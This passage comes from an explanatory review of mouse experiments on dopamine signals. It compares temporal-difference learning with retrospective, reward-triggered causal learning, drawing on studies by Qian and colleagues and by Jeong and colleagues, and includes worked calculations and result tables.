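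The mice also ran along a virtual corridor for sugar water, and again dopamine ramped up only with short spacing, though the change took several days. Floeder and colleagues say they didn't design the experiments to choose between theories. A temporal-difference model could produce the ramps if shorter spacing made the mice discount the future less. If dopamine instead represented value, shorter spacing would have to make the mice discount the future more. Neither assumption has an obvious justification.

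### The temporal-difference defence

The most direct challenge to the retrospective model came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained 30 mice on an odour, A, that was followed by water 75 percent of the time. Odour A began 40 percent of trials, an odour that was never followed by water began 20 percent, and the other 40 percent were blank. For some of the mice, they then replaced the blank trials with trials that had a 75 percent chance of extra water. One group received this water without warning, and another received it after a third odour, C.

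In both groups, half of all the water now followed A, so the backward association had weakened equally. Even so, licking after A fell when the extra water came without warning but not when C signaled it. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups, but much less when C signaled the water. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for the retrospective model, and none reproduced this pattern.

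Whether temporal-difference learning could reproduce it depended on how the learner represented the time between trials.

| Time between trials | Response to A with unannounced extra water | Response to A with announced extra water |
|---|---|---|
| No states | No change | No change |
| A separate state for every step | Falls | Falls about as much |
| One unchanging state | Falls | Falls less, but a good fit needs unusually steep discounting |
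| Two states, for early and late in the wait | Falls | Falls less |

In the fourth version, as time passes, the learner becomes more confident that the next trial is close. The prediction error at A is A's value minus the value just before A, so anything that raises the value of waiting reduces the response to A. Water that may arrive at any moment raises the value of waiting more than water that an odour will announce first.

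Suppose, for illustration, that the delay between an odour and its water halves the water's worth, and so does the average wait for the next trial. The value of A is then 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. Counting only the next trial, the three situations are:

| Extra water | Value just before A | Error at A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375) = 0.075 | 0.300 |
| Unannounced | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.225 | 0.150 |
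| Announced by C | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.375) = 0.150 | 0.225 |

Qian and colleagues built the two states by hand, and such models are often criticised because the modeller is free to choose the states, but some independent evidence supported their choice. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking when they smelled the unrewarded odour and gradually started again as the next trial approached, as if their expectation was rising. A recurrent network that received only the odours and rewards and learned from temporal-difference errors also developed activity resembling the two states, and it matched the dopamine data.

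The retrospective model could still hold if the mice partly confuse C with A. Water after C would then count partly as water after A, and would weaken A's backward association less than unannounced water does. Qian's network did represent the two odours almost identically, but this explanation needs an extra assumption about how similar the odours seem to a mouse.

The defence doesn't explain the speed of learning that Burke and colleagues later measured. Qian and colleagues modelled responses after training, and they themselves call the way the network learned biologically implausible. They suggested that simple temporal-difference models might improve if their settings varied with the task, as the retrospective model's do. A learning rate that depends on the time between rewards would be one such change.

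### Rewards that erase a memory

If learners update a backward association only at rewards, presenting a cue without its reward should leave the memory intact, while presenting rewards without the cue should erase it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice that had learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. The researchers then extinguished A in several ways, extinguished B, and finally retrained the mice on both tones.

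| How the researchers extinguished A | Relearning of A |
|---|---|
| A without sugar water | Within a few trials |
| A without sugar water, mixed with rewarded trials of B | As slow as the first time, and 40 percent never relearned |
| A alone for five days, then only B with sugar water | Slower than relearning of B |
| A alone, then sugar water without any tone | Slow, and so was relearning of B |

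In the third procedure, the mice relearned A more slowly after the rewarded trials with B, even though they had stopped licking in response to A days before those trials and never heard A during them. In a separate experiment with the second procedure, suppressing dopamine when sugar water followed B protected the memory of A. A recurrent network like Qian's did not reproduce the difference between the first two procedures.

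Part of this may have another explanation. Mice that received sugar water after B but not after A had a reason to tell the tones apart, so they may have transferred less of what they learned about B to A during retraining. But that wouldn't explain why sugar water without any tone slowed relearning of both. The main experiments that support learning by looking back from the reward all come from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

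### Does looking back remove the chain?

When learning looks back from the reward, the reward can strengthen a cue from any earlier time in a single step, without going through the moments in between, as long as the cue's trace has survived. A dog can then link the jingle of the leash to the walk whether its owner turned off the television or checked e-mail in between.

It also handles events that different cues share. Suppose the leash jingles 100 times and the car keys rattle 100 times, with a visit to the door each time, but only the leash leads to a walk. The leash comes before every walk, so its forward prediction is 1 × 100/100 = 1. The keys never come before a walk, so theirs is 0. The door also comes before every walk, but there are 200 visits to it, so its prediction is 1 × 100/200 = 0.5. The one-step temporal-difference learner gave all three a value of 0.5.

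Looking back requires a memory that lasts from the cue to the reward, as do PVLV and temporal-difference learning with long eligibility traces. Floeder and colleagues say that looking back depends on how long this memory lasts, and that a memory that lasts too long creates false associations. The retrospective model sets the memory's length from the time between rewards, but Jeong and colleagues simply assumed in 2022 that animals know this time.

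That rule works well when cues come shortly before rare rewards, as in most conditioning experiments, but badly when other rewards fill the delay. If an animal finds the same food every hour and its memory constant is half an hour, a choice made ten hours before a meal leaves a trace of e^(−20), or about two billionths. The animal would need either a separate, much longer memory or some intermediate event it had already learned to value. The retrospective model allows the second option, since a cue that passes the threshold triggers its own search for causes. But learning about a distant cause would then pass from one meaningful event to the one before it, which is still backward chaining, though with far fewer links.
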